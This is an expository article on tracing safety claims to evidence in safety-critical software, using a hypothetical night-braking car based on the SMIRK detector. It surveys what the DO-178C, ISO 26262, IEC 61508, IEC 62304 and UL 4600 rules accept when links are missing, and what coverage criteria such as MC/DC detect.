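# Traceability between safety claims and evidence when AI system dependencies are only partly mapped

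## Safety claims, evidence and trace links

In safety engineering, traceability is the ability to follow recorded links, in both directions, between a claim that a system is safe and the evidence for that claim. The idea is about as old as software engineering. *Traceability Fundamentals* (Gotel, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2012) finds it in a working paper from a 1968 NATO conference on the problems of software, and by the 1980s many national and international standards required it. In practice, the records are usually incomplete.

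A *safety claim* is a statement that a system is acceptably safe in some respect, under stated conditions. *Evidence* is whatever someone offers to support the claim, such as a test result, an analysis, a review or a record of the system in operation. A *trace link* is a recorded connection between two items, such as a requirement and the test that checks it. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes the typical trace link as a comment that an engineer types above a function in the code, giving the number of the requirement the function serves.

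A *dependency* exists between two items when a change in one can make the other false or out of date, even if nobody has recorded it. Trace links are meant to record dependencies, but a project may have links between items that don't depend on each other, and it may also have dependencies that were never linked.

High-level requirements state what the software must do. Low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write the code without further information. In a complete record, links run from the high-level requirements through the low-level ones to the code and tests, and back.

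Certification is the formal decision that a product meets the rules for its sale or use. A regulator makes that decision in some regimes and the manufacturer in others, and the rules differ in how many trace links they require. Some regimes also ask for a *safety case*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organised argument that draws on evidence to show that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the argument convinces the reader. The argument must also explain why the evidence is relevant and sufficient. Trace links let a reader who doubts that explanation find the test report, but they don't supply the explanation itself.

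### A car that brakes for pedestrians at night

Suppose a carmaker claims that its new model brakes for pedestrians at night. Nobody can test that claim without specific conditions, some of which are set by US law. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, published in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), sets out tests in which the car must not touch a mannequin. The dark tests take place on a dry road in light of at most 0.2 lux, roughly that of a full moon, with low beams and high beams tested separately. Test speeds go up to 60 km/h when the mannequin crosses the road, 55 km/h when it stands still and 65 km/h when it moves along the lane ahead of the car.

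The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, proposed on 24 November 2026 to move the main deadline for complying with its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA's announcement, cites preliminary tests in which model year 2025 systems had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light.

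*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) is a good public model for the rest of the chain. It presents a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. The learned component is the part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written instructions. SMIRK is designed only for clear daytime weather on a rural road with at most one pedestrian. The night-time car is therefore a hypothetical version of SMIRK, but the numbers that follow are the real daytime ones.

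SMIRK's top requirement is to start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues split this into two requirements on the learned component, because the system can hurt people either by missing a pedestrian or by braking hard for no reason, which they call ghost braking. They then set numerical targets. For example, the detector, the network that locates pedestrians in the camera image, may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m.

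The data requirements sit below the detector requirements. The images must include every type of pedestrian the car may meet, every angle from which its sensors can capture an upright one, and distances from 10 to 100 m. Borg and colleagues link the two levels with a traceability matrix, a grid with detector requirements down the side, data requirements along the top and a mark wherever one serves the other. They then simulated 4,928 scenarios with a pedestrian and 100 with a plain shape such as a cone, and divided the images into three datasets that share no pedestrian figure. The developers trained the detector on one dataset and tested it on another, and a separate team kept the third for independent checks. On the developers' test images, the detector missed 0.31% of pedestrians within 50 m.

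So the chain for the night-time car runs like this:

1. Safety claim: the car brakes for pedestrians at night, under the stated conditions.
2. System requirement: brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
3. Detector requirement: miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m.
4. Dataset: a particular version, which meets the data requirements for night images.
5. Trained detector: a particular version, which came out of that dataset.
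6. Test result: the miss rate of that detector on images it has never seen.

### How a neural network gets its behaviour

The detector is a neural network, a long sequence of arithmetic operations that turns an image into a set of boxes, each with a score for how likely it is to contain a pedestrian. The arithmetic uses adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose the layout of the operations, collect images in which the correct boxes are already marked, and define a loss function, a formula that expresses how wrong an output is as a single number. Training software runs images through the network, computes the loss, adjusts the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this many times. The engineers check the result on a second set of images, change the layout or settings, and train again. Aravantinos and Diehl call this trial and error. The engineers then compute the final score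 on a third set of images that nobody has used for any of these decisions.

Training changes a neural network's weights but not its program code, so what the network learns is stored in the weights. SMIRK's pedestrian detector has 191 layers and about 7.5 million weights in a file of about 14 MB, and no engineer assigned particular weights to children or dark coats. In ordinary code, an engineer can write a requirement's number above the function that implements it. A file of weights has no place for such a label, so researchers have proposed other trace links for neural networks, such as links to the training data.

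### What the links are for

Engineers follow links downwards to find requirements that nobody implemented. If the requirement about pedestrians who stand still leads to no data and no test, somebody probably forgot it. Engineers follow links upwards to find functions that nobody requested. Aravantinos and Diehl note that code tracing to no requirement may be unnecessary, or may do something unwanted. Links also help engineers work out what a change affects, which is called change impact analysis. If the carmaker corrects some labels in the dataset, the links lead from the new dataset version to the detector, then to its test results, and then to the claim, and engineers need to recheck everything on that path.

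A link records a connection and nothing more. Aravantinos and Diehl are careful to say that a trace is not a structured or formal justification, only a practical device that at least makes people think about one. SMIRK has a nice illustration. One requirement limits false detections to 0.1% of images within 80 m, and the detector on its own produced 0.42%. A link from that requirement to that result would be correct and up to date, and it would lead to a failed test. (Borg and colleagues met the limit by adding a second network, an anomaly detector that rejects images unlike the training data. The rate fell to 0.012%.)

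A passing result can still rest on narrow evidence. The 0.31% result comes from the developers' test images, which contain two pedestrian figures, a woman in casual clothes and a man in business casual. Borg and colleagues kept the child figure for the independent dataset. The link from the 7% limit to the 0.31% result is sound, but the result provides no evidence about children.

### New firmware for the camera

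The camera's supplier then releases new firmware, the software built into the device, which removes more of the grain from dark images. The carmaker's engineers install it, see a cleaner picture and carry on. The detector, dataset and test report are unchanged, but the miss rate in the report was measured on images from the old firmware. Nobody knows the miss rate on images from the new firmware. No link runs from the firmware to the test result, because it never occurred to anyone that the result depended on the firmware.

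There is decent evidence that such a dependency is real. A camera's image signal processor turns raw sensor signals into a finished picture, and *AdaptiveISP* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that these processors significantly influence how well later vision software performs. *ISP4ML* (2019) tested an image classifier on pictures from a different sensor than the one used for training. The classifier lost 4.3% of accuracy when each sensor had processing tuned to it, and 21.8% with no processing. In a comparable case without pedestrians, *POS-ISP* (2026) reports that the object detector YOLOv13 scores 26.9 with a camera's own processing and 35.4 with a processing chain from earlier research. These comparisons swap a whole sensor or processing chain, which is more than most firmware updates do, so they make the dependency credible but don't show how large it would be for any particular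 update.

Recalls give rougher confirmation. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Hyundai was recalling 421,078 vehicles in the US because an error in the front-camera software could make the car brake too early. NHTSA attributes a braking defect in some Volvo plug-in hybrid and electric cars to an over-the-air update meant to fix the rear-view camera. A car could lose its brakes after coasting downhill for at least 1 minute and 40 seconds in certain driving modes. Tesla's recall notice, *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection*, concerns a firmware release that, in some modes, left one camera without the neural network that detects when the camera is blinded.

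SMIRK's own safeguards would probably not catch the new firmware in time. Borg and colleagues require training images in a format representative of the car's sensors, and they compare the colours of any new images with those already in the dataset. But this comparison happens when someone adds images to the dataset, so it would not detect that a camera in a finished car had started to produce different ones. The anomaly detector runs in the car, but it could make things worse. It blocks braking if an image is too unfamiliar, and an object it has rejected once stays rejected. It might therefore reject a real pedestrian in an unusually clean night image.

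The usual remedy is to record the *configuration*, meaning the exact versions of the model, data, tools, safeguards and settings for which the evidence holds. Aravantinos and Diehl anticipated this gap in a footnote, where they call it essential to trace a dataset to its sources, such as the sensors' calibration and driver software versions, but treat the matter as beyond their scope. The carmaker needs that link and another from the test result to the firmware now running in the cars.

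### Five defects in the record

The firmware is one of five things that can be wrong with a path from claim to evidence.

| Defect | In the night-braking example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing item | Nobody ran the test with high beams | A required report does not exist |
| Missing link | The report exists, but the requirement has no link to it | A requirement has no test attached |
| Wrong link | The miss-rate requirement leads to a test of processing speed | A reader compares the two ends |
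| Link out of date | The link leads to a result for detector version 4, and the cars carry version 5 | The version numbers disagree |
| Dependency nobody knows of | New camera firmware changes the images | Nothing in the record |

Inspecting the record can find the first four, though not always with little effort. A short script can list requirements without tests. Finding a wrong link requires a reader who understands both ends, and an outdated link can be found only if somebody wrote down the versions. In *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017), which collects the proceedings of a 2017 workshop, one discussion group remarked on how much effort it takes to identify and fix missing links after the fact. Inspection can still find all four because the record can be compared with an expectation in each case: every requirement should have a test, the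 two ends of a link should concern the same thing, and the versions should match.

An unknown dependency doesn't stand out in the trace record, because most pairs of items in a project have no link and should have none. A project with 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs, and nearly all of those without a link are correct. The missing link between the camera firmware and the test report looks the same as the correct absence of a link between the firmware and the seat heater. If the supplier maintains the firmware, it may not be in the record at all. An experienced reviewer might notice the missing link, but only because of what she knows about cameras. Otherwise, the dependency is discovered only when someone repeats the test with the new firmware or a car hits somebody.

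A good rule would be to link every test result to every component that handles the image before the detector does. This would catch the firmware. However, the rule covers only the components someone has listed, so any component left off the list could still be an unknown dependency.

A figure such as "100% traceability" is a share of the links that somebody expected. Unexpected dependencies are not in the denominator, so the carmaker could report 100% on the day the new firmware goes in.

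## What certification rules accept when links are missing

Certification rules for software list the expected links and what a company may offer when one is missing. Regulators have approved aircraft, cars and medical devices on those terms for decades, so the rules are good evidence of what regulators accept at first approval, though they can't establish whether the substitutes work.

DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, is the most detailed of these texts. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, published it in 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same standard as ED-12C. RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* lists it as the current version. Companies are not formally required to use it. In *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts DO-178C as one way to meet its regulations and lets a company propose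 another that gives an equivalent level of software safety. In 2019, EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a joint task force to work out how to judge such alternatives.

### The links DO-178C requires

How much a company must do depends on the worst effect its software could have. Level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Levels B, C and D cover hazardous, major and minor effects. DASA, the Australian defence aviation regulator, explains that a higher level brings more objectives, and so more confidence in the software. DO-178C has 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B, 62 at level C and 26 at level D, so most of the reduction comes between C and D.

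At levels A to C, trace links must connect system requirements to high-level requirements, high-level requirements to low-level ones, and low-level requirements to source code. Other links run from requirements to test cases, from test cases to test procedures (the instructions for running them), and from procedures to results. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) explains that the test links let a reviewer find requirements that no test covers, test cases that have no procedure, and procedures that nobody ran. The 2011 edition of the standard made the links a separate deliverable, called *trace data*, and required them to work in both directions, but left their format open.

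A link with no explanation can meet this rule and still confuse an auditor. *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* (Wong, 2014) is an interview with the president of Verocel, a company that verifies avionics software. Romanski said that many auditors would ask his engineers to explain how the high-level and low-level requirements fitted together, since one high-level requirement may lead to several low-level ones and vice versa. Verocel therefore writes a commentary for every link that isn't obvious, gives it a version number and reviews it as if it were a requirement. The commentary was Verocel's own idea, and it supplies some of the explanation that a trace link lacks.

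At level D, the applicant must still trace system requirements to high-level requirements and test against them, but need not submit low-level requirements or source code as evidence. The previous edition required developers to produce both, although almost none of the objectives for checking them applied at that level. The committee dropped the requirement to remove this inconsistency. According to Pothon, the main benefit is that companies can use off-the-shelf software at level D when the vendor won't share the code.

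Developers must still be able to regenerate level D software from an archive, which is hard without source code. The official clarification excuses the applicant from showing the code, but not from having it. The exemption also doesn't cover partitioning, the barrier that keeps one program from interfering with another on the same computer. Even at level D, the applicant must document every detail that defines that barrier, because a level D program that breaks through it could disturb a level A one.

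### Requirements with no parent

Suppose engineers writing flight-control software add a watchdog, a timer that restarts the computer if the program stops responding. They write a requirement for the watchdog, implement it and test it, but they cannot trace that requirement up to a system requirement because none mentions a watchdog.

The standard's term for this is a *derived requirement*, which is an unfortunate choice of word. As Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, points out, "derived" here is the opposite of "refined". Such requirements come from development decisions, and not from spelling out a higher requirement in more detail. DO-178C accepts them if the company does the following:

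1. The engineers identify the requirement as derived.
2. They record the reason for its existence.
3. They pass the requirement and the reason to the people responsible for the whole system, including those who carry out the safety assessment, the analysis of what could fail and how badly.
4. The safety assessors work out whether the requirement could cause or worsen a failure.

The watchdog could well affect safety. If a restart takes half a second, the aircraft has no flight-control computer during that time, perhaps just above the runway. The assessors might add a system requirement for a second computer that takes over. The missing upward link therefore leads to a safety analysis, which is arguably more useful than a link to a parent requirement.

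The safety assessors hear of the watchdog only if an engineer labels its requirement as derived. An engineer who wants a matrix without gaps can instead trace it to some broad parent, such as a requirement that the system be reliable. The 2011 edition partly closes this loophole by allowing a requirement that traces to a parent to count as derived if it specifies behaviour beyond what the parent specifies. But no script can apply that definition, and Pothon remarks that using it correctly takes an experienced and mature team.

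### Code that the tests did not reach

Engineers can also look for gaps by starting from the code. They write tests from the requirements, run them and record which parts of the code executed. The check is more thorough at higher levels. Level C covers every statement, while level A applies a demanding rule about individual conditions. Someone must then explain any code that did not execute. *SWE-189*, a page of NASA's software engineering handbook, gives four possible causes.

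Two of them are simple omissions. If a requirement covers the code but nobody wrote a test for it, the engineers write one. If the code does something essential that no requirement mentions, they write the requirement, then test the code against it. If the new requirement is derived, it goes to the safety assessors like any other derived requirement.

Dead code is code that cannot run and is present by mistake. DO-178C's wider term, *extraneous code*, covers anything present by mistake, whether or not it can run. Developers should remove such code. They may keep it in the source files only if they show that it doesn't reach the executable program and have procedures to keep it out of future releases. NASA's handbook is less strict. It allows that leaving such code untested may be acceptable, and suggests that the project manager make sure it can't run by accident.

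Deactivated code is left in a program on purpose, for example because the program serves several aircraft and one of them lacks an optional feature. Under DO-178C, it traces to requirements, but not to any that apply in the current configuration. Developers must declare it in their plans, design a mechanism that prevents accidental activation, and develop it as carefully as the rest of the code. Code they never intend to run in any configuration can get a lower software level or lighter checks.

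This search for gaps works only if the tests come from the requirements. Some companies sell tools that read the code and generate tests from its structure. Such tests can execute every line, which removes all four causes from the report even though nobody has fixed them. Romanski calls the practice a violation of DO-178C, because it risks testing what the code does instead of what it should do. He also objects to companies that measure coverage during system startup, which may mark half the code as covered before a test has checked anything. When Verocel tests a function, it counts coverage only from tests that trace to that function's requirements, and only for the file that contains the function.

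Even careful coverage analysis cannot reveal that a necessary behaviour is missing if nobody wrote a requirement or code for it, because there is no unexecuted code to find.

Another DO-178C objective requires the applicant to analyse how well the tests exercised the dependencies between software components, which arise when components share data or one triggers another. Romanski warns that tools which extract each function and test it alone leave a large gap in this analysis, so Verocel tests functions inside the complete program that will fly. EASA's guidance adds that the analysis relies on good design practice, such as specifying the interfaces and dependencies between components, which means it starts from dependencies that somebody has already written down.

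### Instructions that the compiler added

A compiler translates source code into object code, the instructions that the processor runs, and sometimes adds instructions of its own. For example, when a line of source code stores a number in a list, the compiler may insert a check that the position exists and a jump to an error routine if it doesn't. Tests can execute that line many times without ever taking the jump. A source-level coverage report would still show 100%, because no source line corresponds to the inserted branch.

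The applicant must look for instructions that don't trace directly to the source code only at level A. Engineers analyse the output of the compiler and the other tools that build the executable, identify sequences of such instructions, and verify that they are correct. The edition before DO-178C contained much of this duty in its text but not in its tables of objectives, and people often misunderstood it. DO-178C made it an objective and extended it from the compiler to every tool in the chain. Pothon concludes that comparing source code with the compiler's assembly listing, which regulators had previously accepted, is no longer enough, but notes that the standard still doesn't specify what the extra verification should consist of.

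Under RTCA's supporting guidance, engineers can analyse a representative set of source code sequences instead of the whole program. This assumes that the compiler treats the rest of the program like the sample, which is reasonable but not certain, since an optimising compiler may translate the same line differently depending on the code around it. Verocel avoids the assumption at level A by measuring coverage directly on the machine code. Brauer, Dahlweid and Peleska (2015), in *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software*, describe a tool they built for an Airbus control system to help engineers trace source code to object code. Certification authorities accepted the workflow for level A.

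Evidence also depends on a tool when a code generator's output goes unchecked or a checking tool replaces a human review. The applicant must then *qualify* the tool, which means producing evidence that it works as required. Pothon compares verification to a series of filters, each of which catches some errors. Using one tool's result to justify skipping a further check removes a filter, so at levels A and B the tool needs more rigorous qualification.

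### Software without a usable development record

New aircraft often carry software that a regulator approved under an earlier edition of the standard. Under EASA's procedure, the applicant first searches the software's service history for safety-related difficulties, airworthiness directives (mandatory orders to correct an unsafe condition) and open problem reports, and resolves any that matter for the new installation. The applicant then checks that the old software level is high enough. For instance, software that met level 2 of the 1985 edition counts for levels B, C and D, but not for level A. If both checks succeed and the software needs no modification, the original approval can serve as the basis for the new one, and the applicant does not have to reconstruct the links to the current standard.

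EASA allows companies to develop new software under the 1992 edition of DO-178 if their processes have no known deficiencies, have not changed significantly and have already produced certified software at the same level or higher. A company that does this can't describe the product as meeting DO-178C.

If the old level is too low, the applicant must upgrade the development record under a section of DO-178C that permits reverse engineering. Engineers read the existing code and write the missing requirements from it. Requirements written this way necessarily match the code, including its mistakes. If the code deploys a spoiler too early, the recovered requirement specifies early deployment and the test passes. The links are then complete but give no evidence that the behaviour is right. Romanski's objection to tests generated from code applies equally to requirements recovered from it. The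 aircraft's protection comes from comparing the recovered requirements with system requirements that somebody wrote independently of the code. Any recovered requirement without a parent should then go to the safety assessors.

Some software has no earlier approval, and its vendor may have no suitable documents. The applicant can then offer *service history*, a record of how the software has performed in use. DO-178C sets no minimum number of hours, but an applicant who claims more credit needs more history. The applicant must know which version ran, how people collected the data, what changed during the period, and how similar the old use and environment are to the new ones. Flight hours are the right measure for software that runs continuously, but for landing-gear software the applicant counts the times it had to act. A function that was switched off during the period has no service history,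 however many hours the computer flew.

The aviation bodies don't consider this guidance sufficient. RTCA (2024) recorded that its management committee saw a need for more guidance on using service history and on using off-the-shelf or open-source software under DO-178C. EUROCAE's *WG-117 SG-2* lists a draft supplement on off-the-shelf and open-source software with a target date of June 2026, and a report on service history with a target date of June 2027. In June 2026, the FAA (2026) still listed RTCA's version of the supplement as in work and planned a new circular to go with it.

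### Cars, industrial control and medical devices

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles (second edition, 2018), also requires links between safety requirements, design and tests. Its levels run from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most demanding, which is the reverse of aviation's order. A carmaker can *qualify* an existing software component even if the links inside it are missing. Engineers write down what the component must do in the new car, test it against that description, including under abnormal conditions, and check its known errors. The qualification holds only if the component is unchanged.

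A carmaker can also make a *proven-in-use* argument, which is service history with a number attached. At ASIL D, the target is fewer than one safety-relevant incident per billion hours. If incidents occur at a constant rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−*rt*). The standard uses a confidence level of 70%, so this chance must fall to 0.3 when *r* is one per billion hours, which takes:

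*t* = −ln(0.3) × 10⁹ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁹ hours

A million cars driven 400 hours a year would accumulate this in three years, while a thousand airliners flying 3,000 hours a year would need 400. The calculation also assumes that people report the incidents to the manufacturer and that the new car uses the component as the old ones did. In the example of the night-braking camera, a billion hours with the old firmware would be weak evidence of the detector's miss rate with the new firmware.

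In industrial control, IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010) allows three routes for existing software. The developer can show that the software was originally developed to the standard, show that it is proven in use, or assess it after the fact to make up for development that did not comply. The third route deals directly with missing records. The developer must write requirements for the software's new role, document its design well enough to support the safety claim, and test and review all of it. If the software has functions that the new system doesn't need, the developer must supply evidence that they won't prevent the system from meeting its safety requirements.

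The rules for medical devices are the least demanding. IEC 62304 (2006, amended in 2015) uses the term *software of unknown provenance* for generally available software not developed for the device and for older software without adequate development records. The manufacturer must record the software's name, maker and version. If the software could contribute to an injury, the manufacturer must also specify what it has to do, state what hardware and software it needs to run, and review the supplier's published list of known faults. None of these steps creates a link to the component's own requirements or tests. The fault review also depends on the supplier finding faults and publishing them.

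The 2015 amendment added a provision for legacy software already on the market. The manufacturer compares its records with those the standard requires, then judges whether creating each missing document would reduce risk. If it wouldn't, the manufacturer may leave the document out, with a written rationale for continuing to use the software.

UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), written for autonomous vehicles and similar products, requires a safety case rather than a fixed chain of documents. The argument must address the standard's long lists of topics and pitfalls, though developers can set some items aside if they record why. A missing link is therefore a weakness in the argument, and an independent assessor has to judge how serious it is. Developers must also define indicators that show during operation whether the claims still hold. They are the only mechanism in any of these regimes that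 could routinely expose a dependency nobody knew about, though only after the product is in use.

### Unrequested parts and the Overarching Properties

The FAA has sponsored an attempt to express the common core of all this. It began with an invited workshop in December 2015 and led to three *Overarching Properties*, which Holloway explains in a memorandum that is not official guidance. A product that has all three should be fit for approval:

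- *Intent*: the written requirements correctly and completely capture what the people concerned need, including what safety and the regulations demand.
- *Correctness*: the product does what the written requirements specify, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- *Innocuity*: any part of the product that the requirements don't call for has "no unacceptable impact", meaning none that compromises the safety assessment.

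Innocuity is the property that matters most for missing links. The developer doesn't have to find a parent for every part, but must show that each part without one is harmless. Holloway gives two reasons for not choosing the simpler rule of banning unrequested parts altogether. Companies reuse existing components and may need only some of their functions, and derived requirements need an extra safeguard in case they introduce something unsafe. Dead code that would have to be removed under DO-178C could presumably stay if shown to be harmless.

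Tests of a function can show that it works, but showing that it never does harm can be harder, because the evidence has to cover everything the function might affect. The working group spent much of 2017 and 2018 on criteria for deciding whether a product has the properties of Intent, Correctness and Innocuity. Case studies exposed deficiencies in that approach, and the group turned to explicit written arguments. *From Skepticism to Understanding*, by Daw and Holloway, lists more than a dozen later applications, including an aircraft battery monitor with a neural network. The monitor's developers established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because they doubted how representative the data were. So an argument that a part is harmless can succeed even when nobody has fully shown that the part does its job.

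The properties don't cover dependencies that nobody knows about. Foreseeable conditions include "all known normal and abnormal conditions", and Holloway explains that the word "known" excludes whatever the developers and regulators are unaware of. If the night-braking camera's firmware is outside the product under approval and nobody realises that it matters, the carmaker could argue in good faith that all three properties hold. Holloway does warn that underestimating the range of feasible conditions has historically been more dangerous than overestimating it.

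### Process compliance as evidence

Most of these substitutes assume that following prescribed steps leads to safe software, which critics have long doubted. *Software for Dependable Systems*, a 2007 report by the US National Research Council, argued that developers should make explicit claims about a product and support them with direct evidence, because a good process doesn't by itself make the product dependable. This criticism applies to tracing rules because most links connect one document to the next. If the top requirement is wrong, the code can still implement it faithfully and pass its tests, with every link correct. Holloway repeats the conventional wisdom that many errors, and some would say most, are requirements errors.

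Defenders of these rules usually cite aviation's good safety record, which Daw and Holloway call remarkable and attribute in part to the principles behind the standards. But airliners also have redundant hardware, trained crews and thorough accident investigation, so the record can't show how much the software rules contributed.

A better reply is that nobody has a practical way to do without process evidence. A single computer would take about 114,000 years to run for a billion hours. Holloway accepts that current methods can establish a product's properties with certainty only in impractically simple cases, and therefore considers insight into its development essential. The critics' objection is also slightly too broad, since DO-178C's tests of the compiled program are direct evidence about the product.

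Daw and Holloway reasonably think that checklists work well for mature technology, where people agree on both the objectives and how to meet them. For new technology without that agreement, they think applicants must also justify the objectives. The substitutes below should therefore apply to a new kind of system only if its developers can defend the assumptions in the right-hand column.

| Gap | What the rules accept instead | What the substitute assumes |
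|---|---|---|
| Low-level requirements and code not traced | DO-178C, level D: tests against high-level requirements, and a documented partition where there is one | The effects of failure really are minor, and the partition holds |
| Requirement with no parent | DO-178C: a recorded reason and a safety assessment | Engineers notice that the requirement goes beyond its parent |
| Code not reached because a test or requirement is missing | DO-178C and NASA: write the missing item and test | The new item describes what the code should do, not what it does |
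| Dead code | DO-178C: remove it, or show that it is absent from the executable. NASA: may stay untested, with a rationale | Nothing can bring it back into use |
| Deactivated code | DO-178C: a mechanism that prevents activation | The mechanism works in service |
| Object code with no source | DO-178C, level A: analysis and extra verification. Levels B to D: no specific check | The sample is representative; at lower levels, ordinary tests reveal any harm |
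| Old software with an earlier approval | EASA: the original approval and a review of service problems | The approval was sound, and the new aircraft makes similar demands |
| Missing development records | DO-178C: reverse engineering. IEC 61508: assessment after the fact. IEC 62304, legacy software: a gap analysis and rationale | Somebody checks the recovered requirements against an independent source, and judges the remaining gaps correctly |
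| Existing component with unknown internals | DO-178C: service history. ISO 26262: qualification or proven in use. IEC 61508: proven in use. IEC 62304: stated needs, version and known faults | Future use resembles past use or the tests, and people find and report faults |
| Functions nobody requested | IEC 61508: evidence that they don't defeat the safety requirements. Overarching Properties: an argument for Innocuity | The developers know what the functions can affect |
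| Any gap in the argument | UL 4600: a reasoned safety case, an independent assessor and indicators in operation | The assessor recognises weak reasoning, and the indicators respond before serious harm |

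## Coverage criteria and experiments on what they detect

A coverage criterion specifies what a set of tests must exercise to count as sufficient. Engineers find many missing links only because they measured coverage and had to explain a shortfall, so the choice of criterion partly determines which ones they find.

*Requirements coverage* is the share of requirements adequately tested with both normal and abnormal inputs. *Structural coverage* is the share of the code that those tests exercise. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain why aviation measures both. Programmers nearly always create structure that the top-level requirements don't mention, and tests written from requirements can't confirm that this structure does nothing unwanted. Hayhurst and colleagues also acknowledge that the industry relies on coverage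 partly because nobody has an objective measure of software quality.

Aviation uses three structural criteria, and the number that apply rises with the software level:

- *Statement coverage* (levels A to C): every statement in the program runs at least once.
- *Decision coverage* (levels A and B): every decision comes out true at least once and false at least once. A decision is a true-or-false expression, such as the one that follows "if".
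- *Modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC (level A): in addition, every condition takes both values, and the tests show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision on its own. Conditions are the parts of a decision that "and" and "or" join together.

Decision coverage and MC/DC also require tests to use every entry and exit point in the program. NASA suggests 100% statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC for Class A, its highest class of software, and 100% statement and decision coverage for Class B.

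### Four tests for "A and (B or C)"

Suppose the braking software contains the line "if A and (B or C) then brake". A means an object is in the car's path, B means the camera classifies it as a pedestrian, and C means the radar does. TTF stands for a test in which A and B are true and C is false.

The test TTF makes the car brake, which is enough for statement coverage, but it doesn't show that the car ever refrains from braking. Adding FTF gives decision coverage, because the decision is now true once and false once. But B is true and C is false in both tests, so both would still pass if the programmer had written "if A then brake", and the car would brake for a plastic bag.

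MC/DC takes four of the eight possible combinations:

| Test | A | B | C | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | yes |
| FTF | false | true | false | no |
| TFF | true | false | false | no |
| TFT | true | false | true | yes |

TTF and FTF isolate A because only A differs between them and the outcome changes. TTF and TFF isolate B in the same way, and TFF and TFT isolate C.

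A decision with *n* separate conditions generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, against 2ⁿ for every combination. With 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while trying every combination takes about 69 billion, or 22 years at 100 tests a second. Such large decisions are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a count of 20,256 logical expressions in five level A systems, in which two expressions had 36 conditions or more and 81% had only one. For expressions with one condition, MC/DC requires nothing more than decision coverage.

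Tests can satisfy MC/DC and still miss a wrong threshold. A comparison such as "altitude greater than 2,500" counts as one condition, so tests at 25 and 32,000 satisfy the criterion. Those tests would also pass if the programmer had typed 5,200 instead of 2,500. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing just below, at and just above the threshold, which MC/DC doesn't require.

The criterion also depends on how the programmer lays out the code. Suppose she splits the braking line in two:

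1. pedestrian := B or C
2. brake := A and pedestrian

Three tests, TTF, FFT and TFF, now achieve MC/DC for each line separately. The radar classifies the object as a pedestrian only in FFT, where the path is clear. So no test shows that the radar alone can make the car brake, even though the report shows full coverage and the program behaves as it did before.

### A condition that nobody coded

Suppose the car should also check that its sensor readings are current (condition D), since a frozen picture could make it brake for someone who left the road a minute ago. The correct decision is "A and (B or C) and D", but the programmer forgot D.

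The program is wrong in the three of 16 combinations where A is true, at least one of B and C is true, and the readings are stale. If the test equipment always supplies current readings, the same four tests pass. Statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC are all 100%, because D does not appear in the code and so cannot count as uncovered.

Requirements coverage can expose the omission if a requirement includes D. The engineers would then need a test with stale readings, and the car would fail it by braking. If the requirement's author also forgot D, requirements coverage is 100% too. If the requirement mentions current readings but its only test never supplies stale ones, a traceability matrix would still show the requirement as tested.

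Real software has omissions like this. *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, by Gay, Staats and colleagues, describes an early version of an infusion pump, a device that delivers a drug at a controlled rate. The part that manages infusions had seven known faults. One was that the software had no way to handle simultaneous requests to start and cancel an infusion.

### Does higher coverage mean more faults found?

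Nobody knows how many faults real software contains, so researchers can't count how many a set of tests missed. Instead, they usually plant faults themselves. A tool makes thousands of copies of a program, called *mutants*, each with a small change such as a reversed comparison, and the researchers count how many mutants fail at least one test.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They assembled 31,000 test suites by drawing at random from the developers' tests, with 1,000 suites at each of several sizes, from 3 tests up to 3,000 where the program had enough. For each suite they measured statement coverage, decision coverage and modified condition coverage, a relative of MC/DC.

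Suites with higher coverage caught many more mutants when size was ignored. The rank correlation between coverage and mutants caught was between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 means that both put the suites in the same order. But bigger suites have more coverage and catch more mutants, so Inozemtseva and Holmes compared suites of equal size. The correlation always fell. In Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the comparison. In Joda Time, a date and time library, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero.

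The stricter criteria didn't help either. The three measures ranked the suites almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.91 or 0.92 between them. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that aviation's MC/DC requirement may raise costs without raising quality.

That conclusion goes further than Inozemtseva and Holmes's data. They didn't measure MC/DC itself, none of the five programs controls a vehicle, and their random suites rarely reached very high coverage. Some earlier studies had found a benefit only near full coverage, which is the range aviation works in. Inozemtseva and Holmes reply that such a benefit is useless to most developers. They are right, but level A developers have to reach that coverage anyway.

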